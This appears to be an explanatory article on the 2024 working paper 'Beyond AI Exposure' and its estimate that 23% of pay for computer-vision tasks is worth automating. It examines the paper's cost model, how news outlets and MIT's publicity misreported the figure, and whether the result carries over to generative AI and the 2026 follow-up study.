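# How "Beyond AI Exposure", co-written by Martin Fleming, was received in the debate on AI and jobs

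## What the paper measured and how it differs from exposure studies

*Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) is a working paper by Maja Svanberg, Wensu Li, Martin Fleming, Brian Goehring and Neil Thompson on the economics of replacing human work with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. It estimates that firms in the United States would save money by automating 23% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by pay. Most earlier studies had estimated what AI could do in principle, without considering cost. Journalists took up this lower figure, and economists later used it in growth forecasts.

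Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the corresponding author. The paper grew out of Svanberg's master's thesis, *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor* (2023), which Thompson supervised. Li was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and Goehring led AI research at IBM's Institute for Business Value. Fleming signed as a fellow of The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, after a long career at IBM. His biography on the website of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy lists the posts of chief economist and, from 2010 to 2019, chief analytics officer.

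Fleming's contribution is easiest to trace in the cost figures. The estimate is based on a cost model that Thompson, Fleming, Goehring and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*. Fleming also co-wrote the 2021 case study that supplied the engineering costs. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded *Beyond AI Exposure*, an IBM grant supported the cost model, and IBM's clients provided the case studies behind the model.

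### How exposure studies work

AI exposure is a rating of how far AI could in principle do or speed up the work in a task or occupation, regardless of cost or timing. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which covers large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *GPTs are GPTs* uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about a thousand occupations through some 19,000 tasks and 2,000 more general work activities. Human raters and the model GPT-4 classified these tasks and activities by whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. Work counts as directly exposed if ChatGPT alone would save that much time, and falls into a separate category if someone would first have to build software around the model.

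About 15% of tasks were directly exposed, but the share rose to between 47% and 56% with the extra software. The journal version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that language models with simple interfaces could affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs. That figure rises to just over 46% of jobs when current and likely future software is included. Most of the exposure in the higher estimates therefore depends on tools that somebody has to develop, pay for and fit into a workplace.

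Eloundou and colleagues wrote in their abstract, "We do not make predictions about the development or adoption timeline", and added that technical feasibility "does not guarantee labor productivity or automation outcomes". They called the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and acknowledged that their raters knew language models well but many of the occupations poorly. Their measure does not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one.

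Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, start from abilities instead of tasks. For their original method, crowd workers rated how closely each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, relates to each of 52 human abilities from O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ratings, and an occupation's exposure is the average across its abilities, weighted by their prevalence and importance in that occupation. For the ChatGPT version, Felten and colleagues counted only the ratings for language modelling. Telemarketers scored highest, followed by a long series of university teaching occupations.

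The new scores, which drop nine of the ten applications, correlate with the old ones at 0.979. This suggests that the score reflects something broad about office work and little about any particular technology. The score also has no units of time or money. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to be "agnostic" about whether AI would substitute for workers or assist them, and they offered no date or rate of adoption.

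Such scores are nonetheless influential. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings as "a central empirical input to the future of work debate" and argue that the ratings have widened the gap between research and policy. Svanberg and colleagues similarly complained in 2024 that nearly all the predictions in this literature were vague about the timeline and extent of automation. The one exception they knew of, a McKinsey report, put adoption between 4% and 55%. They also objected to mixing full automation, which is more likely to displace people, with partial automation, which could make them more productive. Thompson repeated this last point to Stackpole in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, an article for MIT's business school.

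The complaint fairly describes what exposure scores leave out, but it is less fair to the researchers who made them, who had mostly disclaimed any forecast. Svanberg and colleagues are also slightly imprecise when they cite Eloundou and colleagues for the claim that language models could at least partially automate about 50% of tasks. The original estimate was that people could do about half of tasks significantly faster with the models.

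### Choosing the tasks and pricing the machine

In the *Beyond AI Exposure* model, a task is cost-effective to automate if a computer vision system could do it and would cost the firm less than the workers who do it now.

Svanberg and colleagues also began with O\*NET, but they found its task descriptions too broad and paired each task with the work activities listed under it. For example, O\*NET lists operating an ultrasound machine and interpreting the images as one task, but they counted only interpreting the images as a vision task. They picked out 190 activities that computer vision might replace, reviewed by hand the 1,922 pairs that contained them, and kept 420, of which 414 occur in US non-farm business.

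"Beyond AI Exposure" defines "vision tasks" to cover much less than all the work for which people need their eyes. It excludes driving and flying, because a camera system would need prohibitively complex equipment around it, and work that needs new criteria every time, such as a costume attendant checking how clothes look under stage lights. It also excludes reading gauges, because a digital sensor is cheaper than a camera, and looking done as part of another activity, such as spotting contraband while searching a cell. These exclusions are sensible for a study of image recognition.

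"Beyond AI Exposure" also estimated how accurate a system would have to be at each task. Earlier researchers had asked AI experts about jobs the experts did not know. Svanberg and colleagues used Prolific, an online survey platform, to ask people familiar with each occupation for the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. They collected an average of nine answers per task. For 33 tasks they found no respondents, so they used the average for the other tasks, 92% accuracy. The respondents also said whether images of the work already existed and how expensive new ones would be, on a scale from "very cheap" to "very expensive". Svanberg and colleagues converted these ratings into dollars with their own formula, up to $31.25 per labelled image. They also tried to survey people about the complexity of tasks but could not get reliable answers, so they estimated it themselves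 from the number of categories a system would have to tell apart.

The cost model turns accuracy into a quantity of data. It assumes that a firm starts from a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of the task. For a model of that kind the fitted equation of Thompson and colleagues comes to:

log₁₀(error) = −0.813 − 0.123 × log₁₀(examples) + 0.609 × complexity + 0.622 × type

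Here "type" is 0 if the system sorts whole images into categories and 1 if it has to label the regions within an image. Because the coefficient on examples is small, a firm needs nearly 300 times as many examples to halve the error rate. This is why Svanberg and colleagues treat accuracy as expensive and expect a system that matches a human to become affordable before one that does better.

The evidence behind the equation is thin. Thompson and colleagues had 48 data points from an earlier academic study and usable figures from only 14 of their 35 IBM case studies. They fitted the model on eight of those 14 and tested it on the other six. In five, its prediction came within a few percentage points of the real error rate. In the sixth, it predicted an error rate of 1% when the real rate was 45%. Svanberg and colleagues then run the equation backwards, from a target error rate to the data required,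 so a modest miss in the error rate becomes an enormous one in the amount of data. About 40% of their vision tasks need more than 95% accuracy, which is beyond anything in the original data. They seem undecided about how much this matters. In their results they report no substantial change when they extrapolate with other researchers' curves, but in their limitations they warn that the extrapolations can have "more substantial effects".

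Thompson and colleagues left staff out of their cost model, so Svanberg and colleagues took staff costs from the 2021 case study. That study describes a six-month project to forecast demand from time-series data, not a vision project. The team cost $1,765,000 for building the system and $242,840 a year for maintaining it, and "Beyond AI Exposure" applies both figures to all 414 tasks. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each account for over 80% of the building cost, while the rate for the client's own engineers was $16,666 a month. The baseline is therefore close to the price of hiring consultants to build a custom system, which many firms do, though there are cheaper ways to get one.

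Computing costs little by comparison. At the paper's price of $0.34 per hour for a graphics processor, running the system costs at most about $800 a year for each full-time worker's worth of labour it replaces. "Beyond AI Exposure" assumes that a system lasts five years and needs retraining every year, and it discounts future costs at 5%.

Labour costs are calculated over the same five years and at the same discount rate. A firm's labour cost for a task is the occupation's average wage, multiplied by about 1.45 to cover benefits, by the task's share of the job and by the number of people in the firm who do that job. The last two figures are rough. The task's share of the job comes from O\*NET's ratings of how important each task is, and Svanberg and colleagues concede that a task's importance may not match the time it takes or the pay it accounts for. Public data don't include the number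 of people in each firm who do a given job, so they assume that a typical workplace has ten occupations of equal size. This assumption would make a specialised inspection company look like a worse candidate for automation than it is.

*Beyond AI Exposure* gives the example of a bakery that could use a camera to check ingredients for spoilage. O\*NET data imply that checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties. Five bakers at $48,000 a year earn $240,000 in total, so the bakery could save at most $14,400 a year, as Svanberg, Li and colleagues calculate in *Which Tasks Are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?*, their 2024 research brief for MIT. Over five years, at the paper's discount rate, those savings are worth about $65,000, or $95,000 with benefits. The engineers would cost about $2.87 million over the same period. On these numbers, a bakery would need around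 150 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering, and it would still have to buy data and computing.

*Beyond AI Exposure* compares only costs because it assumes that the machine is exactly as capable as the worker, and so equally valuable to the firm. It argues that a less capable system could not replace a worker, since a person who made as many errors would be fired. This rules out the case in which a cheap, mediocre system does the easy part of a task and a person does the rest. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), by Li, Thompson and Fleming, covers that case by letting the firm choose how accurate a system to buy. It finds that partial automation is frequently the cheapest option, and describes it as often the rational long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. This revises the 2024 rule, under which a task either goes to the machine or stays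 with the worker.

### The base results

Svanberg and colleagues found that 36% of jobs in US non-farm business include at least one vision task, and that 8% include at least one that is cost-effective for the firm to automate. But vision tasks make up only 2% to 30% of any occupation, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of how much work is affected. The paper's preferred measure is compensation, meaning wages plus benefits. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of compensation, and those that are cost-effective to automate account for 0.4%.

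Dividing the smaller number by the larger gives 23% in both cases, after allowing for rounding. The second 23%, a share of the pay for vision tasks, is the one that matters. It is easy to misquote as a share of the tasks themselves, and "Beyond AI Exposure" does so when it concludes that "77% of vision tasks" are not economical to automate. The 0.4% is at least as important. If every firm replaced its workers in every vision task where that was profitable, the change would affect one dollar in 250 of US non-farm compensation.

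Firm size drives the result. A company with 5,000 employees is larger than 99.9% of American firms, and it could cost-effectively automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The median employee works in a firm where almost none of it is worth automating. The potential sits in very large employers, and the sectors that contribute most are retail, health care, and transport and warehousing. (All this supposes that each firm builds its own system; the share is far higher if many firms use the same one.)

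Task values also vary widely. Some tasks would not justify a system that cost $1,000, because wages are low, the firm is small and the task is a small part of the job. Others would justify one that cost more than $100 million. Each equal increase in the share worth automating therefore requires costs to fall by the same multiple. This makes the 23% figure somewhat robust to mistakes in the inputs. When the authors changed their cost assumptions one at a time, the share never rose above 33%. The figure is less robust if several assumptions are wrong in the same direction, which is possible because the authors based the price of every system on a single consultancy project.

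### The comparison with unemployment records

Svanberg and colleagues also tested their measure against what had happened to workers. They used a method from *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, for which Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) had collected records from every US state's unemployment insurance office. "Unemployment risk" is the number of people from an occupation group who receive unemployment benefits, divided by that number plus the number still employed in the group. Frank and colleagues calculated it for each state and month from 2010 to 2020 and checked how much of the variation each exposure score explained.

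Most of the other measures explained very little. An earlier score by Felten and colleagues managed 1.2%, and a famous 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne 0.1%. The best, by Melanie Arntz and colleagues, reached 10.7%. Svanberg and colleagues added a regression that explained 10.9% with two variables, the share of vision tasks in each group and a score for how close those tasks are to being cheaper to do by machine. They called this result particularly noteworthy because they had considered only computer vision, while the other measures covered many more kinds of automation.

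The result is better read as a reason to doubt the test. "Beyond AI Exposure" leads Arntz and colleagues by 0.2 percentage points, and it uses two variables where they use one. Exposure and cost went into the same regression, so the result doesn't show how much was added by the cost information, which was the paper's whole contribution. The data cover broad occupation groups such as "healthcare support", which mix jobs that have many vision tasks with jobs that have none.

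A bigger problem is that computer vision can hardly have caused much of the unemployment of 2010 to 2020. "Beyond AI Exposure" itself says that the tasks worth automating "have only recently become attractive to automate", and it cites survey evidence that fewer than 6% of US firms use AI-related technologies. The groups with more vision work probably lost jobs more often for other reasons, such as seasonal demand or low formal qualifications, and the measure reflected that.

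In the journal version of their study, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) found that all the exposure scores together explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk. Education, skills, state, year and season explained 57.4% without the scores, and adding the scores raised that to 75.5%. They take the increase as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but say they have not established causation. Svanberg and colleagues ran their regression without any such controls. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) applies the same measure of risk to occupations exposed to language models. It found that these occupations were already doing worse before ChatGPT's release, so a group can score high on exposure and do badly before the technology reaches the public.

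A fairer test of the paper's idea would be whether costs help explain where firms adopt AI. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this with an index that weighs the productivity and cost of AI against the productivity and pay of workers. The index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. Some of that fit may be circular, because they infer the cost of AI from the adoption they observe. Still, the two measures differ substantially for about 30% of workers, so leaving out costs does change the results.

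## How the press reported the paper

The first reports appeared on Monday 22 January 2024. Bloomberg's story ran on Bloomberg Law as *Humans Still Cheaper Than AI in Vast Majority of Jobs, MIT Finds* (2024), and Fortune reprinted it that evening as Saritha Rai's *AI far too expensive to replace humans in most jobs* (2024). CNN ran Catherine Thorbecke's *We may not lose our jobs to robots so quickly*, and Euronews ran Pascale Davies's *AI is too expensive to replace humans in jobs right now*. In the technology press, SiliconANGLE ran *MIT study shows AI is still too costly* (2024), a headline that, like the others, does not mention computer vision.

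Reporters were already writing about AI and jobs that month. The World Economic Forum had met in Davos the week before, and Rai quoted Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, who called AI systems "fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Davies quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in Davos that AI with human-like abilities would change jobs "much less than we all think". The International Monetary Fund had just warned that AI could affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide.

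All these stories presented the paper as evidence against rapid job loss. Thorbecke saw "hopeful implications for policymakers", and SiliconANGLE concluded that the fear of AI taking many jobs "appears to be exaggerated". The stories were broadly right, since "Beyond AI Exposure" argues that automation will be gradual, but they were wrong about how much of the economy its result covers.

### From pay for vision tasks to "most jobs"

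The 23% figure is a share of the pay for vision tasks, but most stories left out part of that description. The least precise version is in ConsumerAffairs' *Why AI probably won’t take over your job*, which also reduces the study to two occupations, teaching and property appraisal.

| Source | What the 23% is a share of |
|---|---|
| Svanberg and colleagues | pay for vision tasks |
| Rai | "workers, measured in terms of dollar wages" |
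| Thorbecke | wages for "jobs that could potentially be done by AI tools" |
| Davies | "workers' wages" |
| SiliconANGLE | "workers' wages" in jobs such as appraiser, teacher and baker |
| ConsumerAffairs | "workers" |

Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm business, so 23% of that is about 0.4% of all pay. A reader who thought AI could profitably replace 23% of workers would have overestimated the result by a factor of about sixty. It would also be strange to find that result comforting, since it would put nearly a quarter of the workforce at risk straight away.

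The "most jobs" headlines cover work for which Svanberg and colleagues did not estimate the cost of AI. That work earns the other 98.4% of pay, and the paper does not show whether AI is too expensive for it. The headlines are true in one narrow sense: 92% of jobs contain no task that is worth giving to a computer vision system. But cost is the reason in only 28% of all jobs, and the remaining 64% contain no vision tasks at all.

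Even for vision tasks, the description "too expensive" is based on the assumption that every firm builds its own system. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if a single system could do a task for the whole economy, AI would already be cheaper than workers for tasks that account for 88% of the pay for vision work. They doubt that vendors could reach that scale soon. Rai mentioned that AI-as-a-service could make more uses viable, but did not give the 88% figure.

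Thorbecke also wrote, incorrectly, that the study had found a "vast majority of jobs previously identified as vulnerable to AI" not worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues priced only their own list of vision tasks, not the much longer lists in the exposure studies. MIT News, the university's news office, repeated Thorbecke's sentence in its digest of press coverage. IBTimes UK claimed that the results "contradicted" much larger estimates, such as one from Goldman Sachs that AI could automate 25% of the labour market. They did not, because the study covered only computer vision and the larger estimates covered all AI technologies.

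The occupations that reporters chose as examples are also puzzling. Rai, Davies and SiliconANGLE all used teachers and property appraisers, which appear in the paper only in an appendix table that matches two government lists of job codes. The paper's data exclude public schools, where most American teachers work, and Thompson said in Rai's article to expect less automation in real estate.

"Beyond AI Exposure" misleadingly says in its conclusion that even if costs fell by 20% a year, firms would have to wait "decades" for the automation of vision tasks to pay off. Taken literally, this contradicts the paper's finding that 23% of the work is already worth automating, so it must refer to the remaining tasks. Davies and SiliconANGLE repeated the claim without that qualification. Alfonso Maruccia exaggerated it further in *MIT study finds limited impact of AI on jobs requiring visual tasks*,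 a report for the website TechSpot, writing that full automation would not be viable "for the majority of the workforce for decades to come".

### What MIT had announced

MIT's own publicity was already less precise than the paper. The announcement from its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), *Rethinking AI's impact*, first gives the result correctly, as 23% of wages paid for tasks involving vision. The next sentence restates this as "about one-fourth of the jobs" that depend heavily on vision. The two are not equivalent, because most of a job would remain even where a vision task is worth automating. The announcement also omits the 1.6% and the 0.4%, which would have shown reporters how small the affected share of the economy was.

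MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) published *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024) a day after the first news stories. According to its subheading, AI will displace only "one-quarter of potential tasks–and jobs" in the near term. This wording leaves out that the study covered only computer vision, which the article's text does explain, and turns a finding about what would be profitable into a forecast of what will happen. Thompson had been just as brief in a social media post on 22 January, writing that firms would want AI for only "one-quarter of tasks that could be automated". TradingView's *MIT/IBM study reveals humans are still more ‘economically attractive’ workers than AI* reproduces the post.

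MIT CSAIL also quoted an outside economist, Antonin Bergeaud of the business school HEC Paris, who concluded that "a much smaller share of the labor market is at risk of automation" than exposure studies imply. The paper found this only for vision tasks, so applying it to the whole labour market was an extrapolation. Its appearance in the university's own announcement gave journalists some encouragement to generalise from vision to AI as a whole.

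In the announcement, Fleming compared AI-as-a-service with the chip industry, where many companies now design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Fleming said software, cloud and consulting firms might likewise create "a class of companies specializing in AI-as-a-Service at scale". This view is a little more hopeful about such services than the paper, which predicts that falling costs will do more than shared platforms to spread computer vision. Fleming also argued that broad economic benefits would come only with a "fundamental transformation" in how firms and workers operate. The Robot Report, a trade publication, carried that remark, while the general news stories quoted Thompson.

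### Reports that stated the limits

Some outlets were more careful. The Decoder put the limit in its headline, *Visual AI may change the job market slower than expected*, reminded readers that the researchers "only looked at visual tasks", and discussed studies of language models separately. IBTimes UK was confused about Goldman Sachs, but it gave both the 1.6% and the 0.4%, and said that the study left out chatbots and image generators and did not consider AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Maruccia listed much the same limits, which makes the line about "the majority of the workforce" harder to explain.

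Trade publications reported the paper well, perhaps because each had to work out what it meant for one kind of reader. CIO Dive, which covers corporate technology, wrote only about companies that want to automate visual inspection. Going Concern, which is written for accountants, specified "Not all jobs" in *AI Probably Won't Be Taking Over All the Inventory Counts* and picked out the one vision task that auditors would recognise.

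Most of these reports mentioned IBM's involvement. Rai, Davies and Going Concern named the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab as the funder, and CIO Dive and Maruccia mentioned IBM's Institute for Business Value. SiliconANGLE named the funder but described all five authors as MIT researchers, although Fleming and Goehring were not. Rai, Davies and Maruccia did not mention that the assumed price of a system came from an IBM consulting project. The assumed price affects the 23% figure more directly than the funding does.

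### What Thompson told reporters

In interviews, Thompson was usually more balanced than the headlines. Thorbecke quoted Thompson as saying that AI had a lot of potential to replace tasks but that "it's not going to happen immediately". IBTimes UK reported that Thompson told TechCrunch the team had found "significant potential for AI to automate tasks", many of them "not yet attractive to automate". According to The Decoder, Thompson told Time that the change was not close enough to cause immediate chaos, so governments had time to act, for example by retraining workers. In a New Scientist passage excerpted by MIT News, Thompson said that for many conceivable uses of AI "cost-wise you just wouldn't want to do it".

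Thompson gave the clearest warning in an interview with CNBC Make It. NYSSCPA, an accountants' society, reported the interview in *MIT Study*, under a headline saying that AI did not immediately threaten most workers. Thompson called the findings "encouraging news about job replacement", but added that "even in the short run" some workers would lose their jobs or see their duties change. In the interview with MIT IDE, Thompson likewise expected "significant automation" within a few years, though much of it "could easily take a decade or so".

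"Beyond AI Exposure" predicts in its abstract that job displacement from AI will be "substantial, but also gradual". NYSSCPA, Going Concern and Stackpole, in the article for MIT's business school, repeated both adjectives. Rai, Thorbecke, Davies and SiliconANGLE reported only that change would be slow.

Press reports left out the half of the paper's conclusion with less support, that the effect would be "substantial". Svanberg and colleagues write that "we should expect a significant shock to the labor market" as firms automate the tasks that have recently become worth automating. Those tasks account for 0.4% of pay. In their fastest cost scenario, in which system costs halve every year, firms would automate 6–8% of vision work annually at the peak, or about 0.1% of all pay. By comparison, American private employers eliminated about 11% of their jobs in an average year between 2017 and 2019,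 and created slightly more. "Substantial" could describe the effect on vision tasks or be a guess about AI in general, but the paper's numbers do not show a substantial effect on the whole labour market.

### Figures that are not in the paper

Rai also reported that the study collected data on about 1,000 visually assisted tasks in 800 occupations. According to Rai, firms could automate only 3% of these tasks cost-effectively today, but that could rise to 40% by 2030 if data became cheaper and accuracy improved. Davies repeated the first two numbers. SiliconANGLE repeated all of them but gave 2026 as the date for the 40%, possibly confusing it with a sentence it quotes from the paper, in which half of vision tasks become worth automating by 2026 if costs halve every year.

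The paper's text contains none of these results. It identifies 414 vision tasks, not 1,000. The nearest match is in an appendix, where Svanberg and colleagues start from 1,016 occupations and discard 149, leaving 867. That could explain the 800 occupations, but 867 is the number they searched, not the number with vision tasks. The appendix could explain the 1,000 tasks only if somebody mistook occupations for tasks.

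The 3% need not contradict the 23%. A count of tasks can give a much lower share than a sum of pay, because the tasks worth automating tend to be those that many people do. But Rai's story gave both numbers without explaining how they fit together. The figures may come from an earlier version of the analysis. The abstract of Svanberg's 2023 thesis does not contain them either, but it concludes, more harshly than the paper, that computer vision has an advantage over human labour only "in the very largest enterprises". A share as low as 3% would fit that conclusion, but this is only a guess about where the numbers came from.

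The first two reappeared in November 2026 in a Fortune commentary, *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026), by Thompson, one of the paper's authors, and a colleague, Damian Saccocio. They described the study as covering "about 1,000 vision tasks in roughly 800 U.S. occupations". This makes it more likely that the numbers came from the research team than that a reporter misread the paper, although Thompson and Saccocio could have taken them from the old coverage.

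They reported the 23% figure better than most of the 2024 stories did. They gave it as a share of the wages paid for vision tasks, "at the costs of the time". They did not say that the paper was nearly three years old, or that vision tasks account for only a small share of all pay. They argued that businesses should judge AI by its full cost per task, including the cost of checking and correcting its work. They updated the bakery example to fit this argument, writing that a factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year might automate its ingredient checks, while a corner bakery would not. But they wrote that generative AI "is different", because a general-purpose model priced by use costs far less to start using than a custom vision system.

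## Whether a result about computer vision holds for generative AI

The main objection to using the 23% figure outside computer vision is that firms get generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) differently. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that each firm pays a team to fine-tune and maintain its own system for each task. Firms usually rent generative AI as a general model that can serve thousands of firms and many kinds of task. If it works with little or no customisation, most of the $2.87 million that "Beyond AI Exposure" estimates for engineering no longer applies. The objection matters beyond this paper because the economist Daron Acemoglu applied the 23% to all AI in a growth forecast, which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed.

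The objection holds against the estimate in "Beyond AI Exposure" but weakens the method much less, because a firm that rents a model still has to compare the full cost of using it with the wages it would save.

### The reply in the 2024 paper

Svanberg and colleagues anticipated much of this. They argue that foundation models do not undermine their method, because their cost model already starts from one and counts only the cost of adapting it. This is true, but they assumed a modest model, the size of VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, and trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Such a classifier is of little use for a new task until somebody fine-tunes it. They concede that their results would change if foundation models could increasingly do workers' tasks without fine-tuning.

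Fleming and his co-authors doubted that general models would entirely replace specialised ones, partly because the models' developers would lack the data. Much of the visual work that people do is not recorded on camera, and firms may keep their recordings private. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No developer is likely to have enough pictures to identify that firm's products, let alone every firm's. They also expected progress to slow, because small improvements in vision models would soon cost billions of dollars.

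The paper's argument about data has held up better than its argument about progress. A general model cannot identify a part it has never seen, although a firm may be able to include a few pictures in the prompt instead of retraining the model. Progress has not stalled in the way "Beyond AI Exposure" suggested it might, and by mid-2026 some general models could outperform ordinary people at a narrow visual judgement after being given four examples.

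They conceded more about language, which they said seems to generalise across contexts "to a much greater extent than vision", perhaps because developers have more comprehensive text data and language models learn better from unlabelled examples. Fine-tuning should also be cheaper, since many firms already store customer chats, emails and internal documents. But they still expected firms to need fine-tuning, for example to teach a model about specific products. They compared AI to database software, which is useful almost everywhere but often requires expensive customisation.

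The product example is weak, because a firm can give a language model its catalogue to consult. The database comparison is stronger, because connecting a model to a firm's records and procedures costs money whether or not anyone retrains it. The dispute depends on what fraction of language tasks need no fine-tuning, a question Svanberg and colleagues left to future work. Without that fraction, nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 23% figure for language.

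### How far the result depends on scale and set-up cost

"Beyond AI Exposure" includes a "bare-bones" case, in which data and computing are free and the firm pays only for a small engineering team. Svanberg and colleagues consider this case partly because a foundation model might already be fit for the task. The tasks worth automating then account for 49% of the pay for vision tasks, up from 23%, which is 0.79% of all pay.

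"Beyond AI Exposure" calls these assumptions "extremely aggressive", which is fair for data and computing but not for staff. Two engineers spend 80% of their time on the system for six months and 30% in every later year, with a little help from a specialist in the task. This costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year, or about $723,000 over five years at the paper's discount rate. More than three-quarters of the total is for maintenance. The bakery in the paper's example would still need about 38 bakers to cover the cost, compared with around 150 in the base case.

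A firm whose employees use a chatbot subscription has no such team, so 49% is not an upper limit for general models. The figure may be a reasonable guide for a firm that wants to automate a whole task, since somebody has to connect the system to the firm's work and keep it running.

Sharing a system changes the result far more, raising the figure to 88% if one system serves the whole economy. Most of this increase occurs even if each system serves only one narrowly defined industry. A general model sold by subscription is similar, because the developer pays for training once and recovers the cost from many customers. One model can also spread that cost over many tasks, whereas Svanberg and colleagues assumed a separate system for each task.

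But the 88% figure excludes costs that would remain with a subscription. Svanberg and colleagues added up the pay of everyone who does a task and compared it with the cost of developing and running one system. They did not include the cost of selling the system to each firm, installing it or changing how people work.

Fleming and his co-authors discuss these obstacles only qualitatively, and doubt that vendors could overcome them quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, and systems that do generalise have become much more expensive to train. Vendors have to win customers one at a time, often against resistance from managers and workers, and the paper cites a sales blog that puts success rates in business software as low as 20%. Firms may also refuse to share the data that a vendor needs. In the paper's simulations, shared systems bring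 significant automation within a decade if their reach grows by 20% a year, but take decades to achieve their full potential if it grows by 5% a year.

General models have avoided some of these obstacles. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, cites surveys in which the share of US workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. Workers can open an account without waiting for a vendor to persuade their employer. Svanberg and colleagues expected shared vision systems to spread much more slowly, but their doubts were about firms replacing workers in a task, while these surveys measure how many workers use the tools.

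### The 2026 follow-up

Li, Fleming, Thompson and four colleagues returned to the subject in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, whose model allows a firm to automate only part of a task. They found that when each firm builds its own system, the vision work worth automating accounts for about 11% of pay for all vision work. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

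The estimates draw on a 2023 survey of 3,778 people. The authors call them domain experts, which is generous, since they were adults recruited on Prolific who had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the occupation. The authors used the model GPT-4o to estimate how many separate visual judgements each task involves, how many categories each judgement has and how much of the task is visual. Five researchers checked its answers. To find out what accuracy costs, the authors fine-tuned an image model under 80 combinations of task complexity, model size and amount of data.

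Their main innovation is a formula that converts a system's accuracy into saved labour:

share of labour saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

H stands for uncertainty about the right answer. H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is what remains after the system answers, and H_required is what remains after a typical worker finishes. If the system does as well as the worker, the share is 1 and the firm can fully automate the visual work. Otherwise the system narrows the possibilities and a person does the rest. In one example, a small system saves 80% of the labour in a choice between two categories, such as defective or sound, but only 35% when there are 500 categories.

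The formula assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty left for them to resolve. Most of the evidence for this comes from psychology experiments on reaction and reading times, which involve tasks very different from most jobs. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment with radiologists in which AI predictions did not always make diagnoses more accurate, so people may not use a system's help as efficiently as the formula implies.

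The fall from 23% to 11% is surprising at first. Partial automation gives firms an extra option, so more tasks should be worth automating to some degree. But several other assumptions changed as well:

| Assumption | Svanberg and colleagues | *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost over five years | $2.87 million | $3.49 million |
| Retraining | once a year | six times a year |
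| Accuracy needed to replace a worker | the worst that a qualified worker could have | typical of current workers |
| Systems needed for a task | one | one for each visual judgement |
| Pay that counts as saved | pay for the whole task | pay for the visual labour saved |

These changes make systems more expensive or reduce the savings from them. Inspecting a light truck, for example, involves about 20 judgements, such as whether the oil level is adequate, and the follow-up counts the cost of data and training separately for each. The higher engineering cost is that of the old IBM project, adjusted for wage growth, and the price of computing is still the $0.34 an hour that Svanberg and colleagues took from a 2023 price list. The 11% is therefore not evidence that AI became less attractive after 2024. The 2.4% is not a direct replacement for the 23% either, because it excludes tasks where full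 automation would cost less than human labour but partial automation would cost even less.

Sharing systems has an even larger effect than in 2024. The share worth automating reaches 96.7% if one system serves each narrowly defined industry and 99.6% if one serves the whole economy, although this is still less than 4% of all US pay. Full automation accounts for 95.8 of those 99.6 percentage points, which undercuts the paper's message that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. Partial automation makes up most of the small share worth automating when firms build systems alone, but it becomes rare when everyone shares one system. Some complex work is an exception. With industry-wide systems, airport security screeners could hand over almost all their visual tasks, but zoologists, who may have to tell apart some 260 species, could hand over less than half of theirs.

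Fleming and his co-authors extend the argument to language models because, they argue, these also show diminishing returns, with each gain in accuracy taking more data, computing or model size than the last. They call the framework "modality-agnostic" and expect a considerably larger share of automation to be affordable once the framework covers language.

Diminishing returns are well documented, but who bears the rising cost of accuracy depends on how a firm gets its AI system. A firm that fine-tunes its own system bears the cost itself. When a firm rents a general model, the developer bears most of the cost and spreads it over all its customers. "Beyond AI Exposure" acknowledges that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell models at a known price per use, and that for some tasks a foundation model is good enough without fine-tuning. For those tasks, the paper's results for shared systems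 are a better guide than the 11%.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

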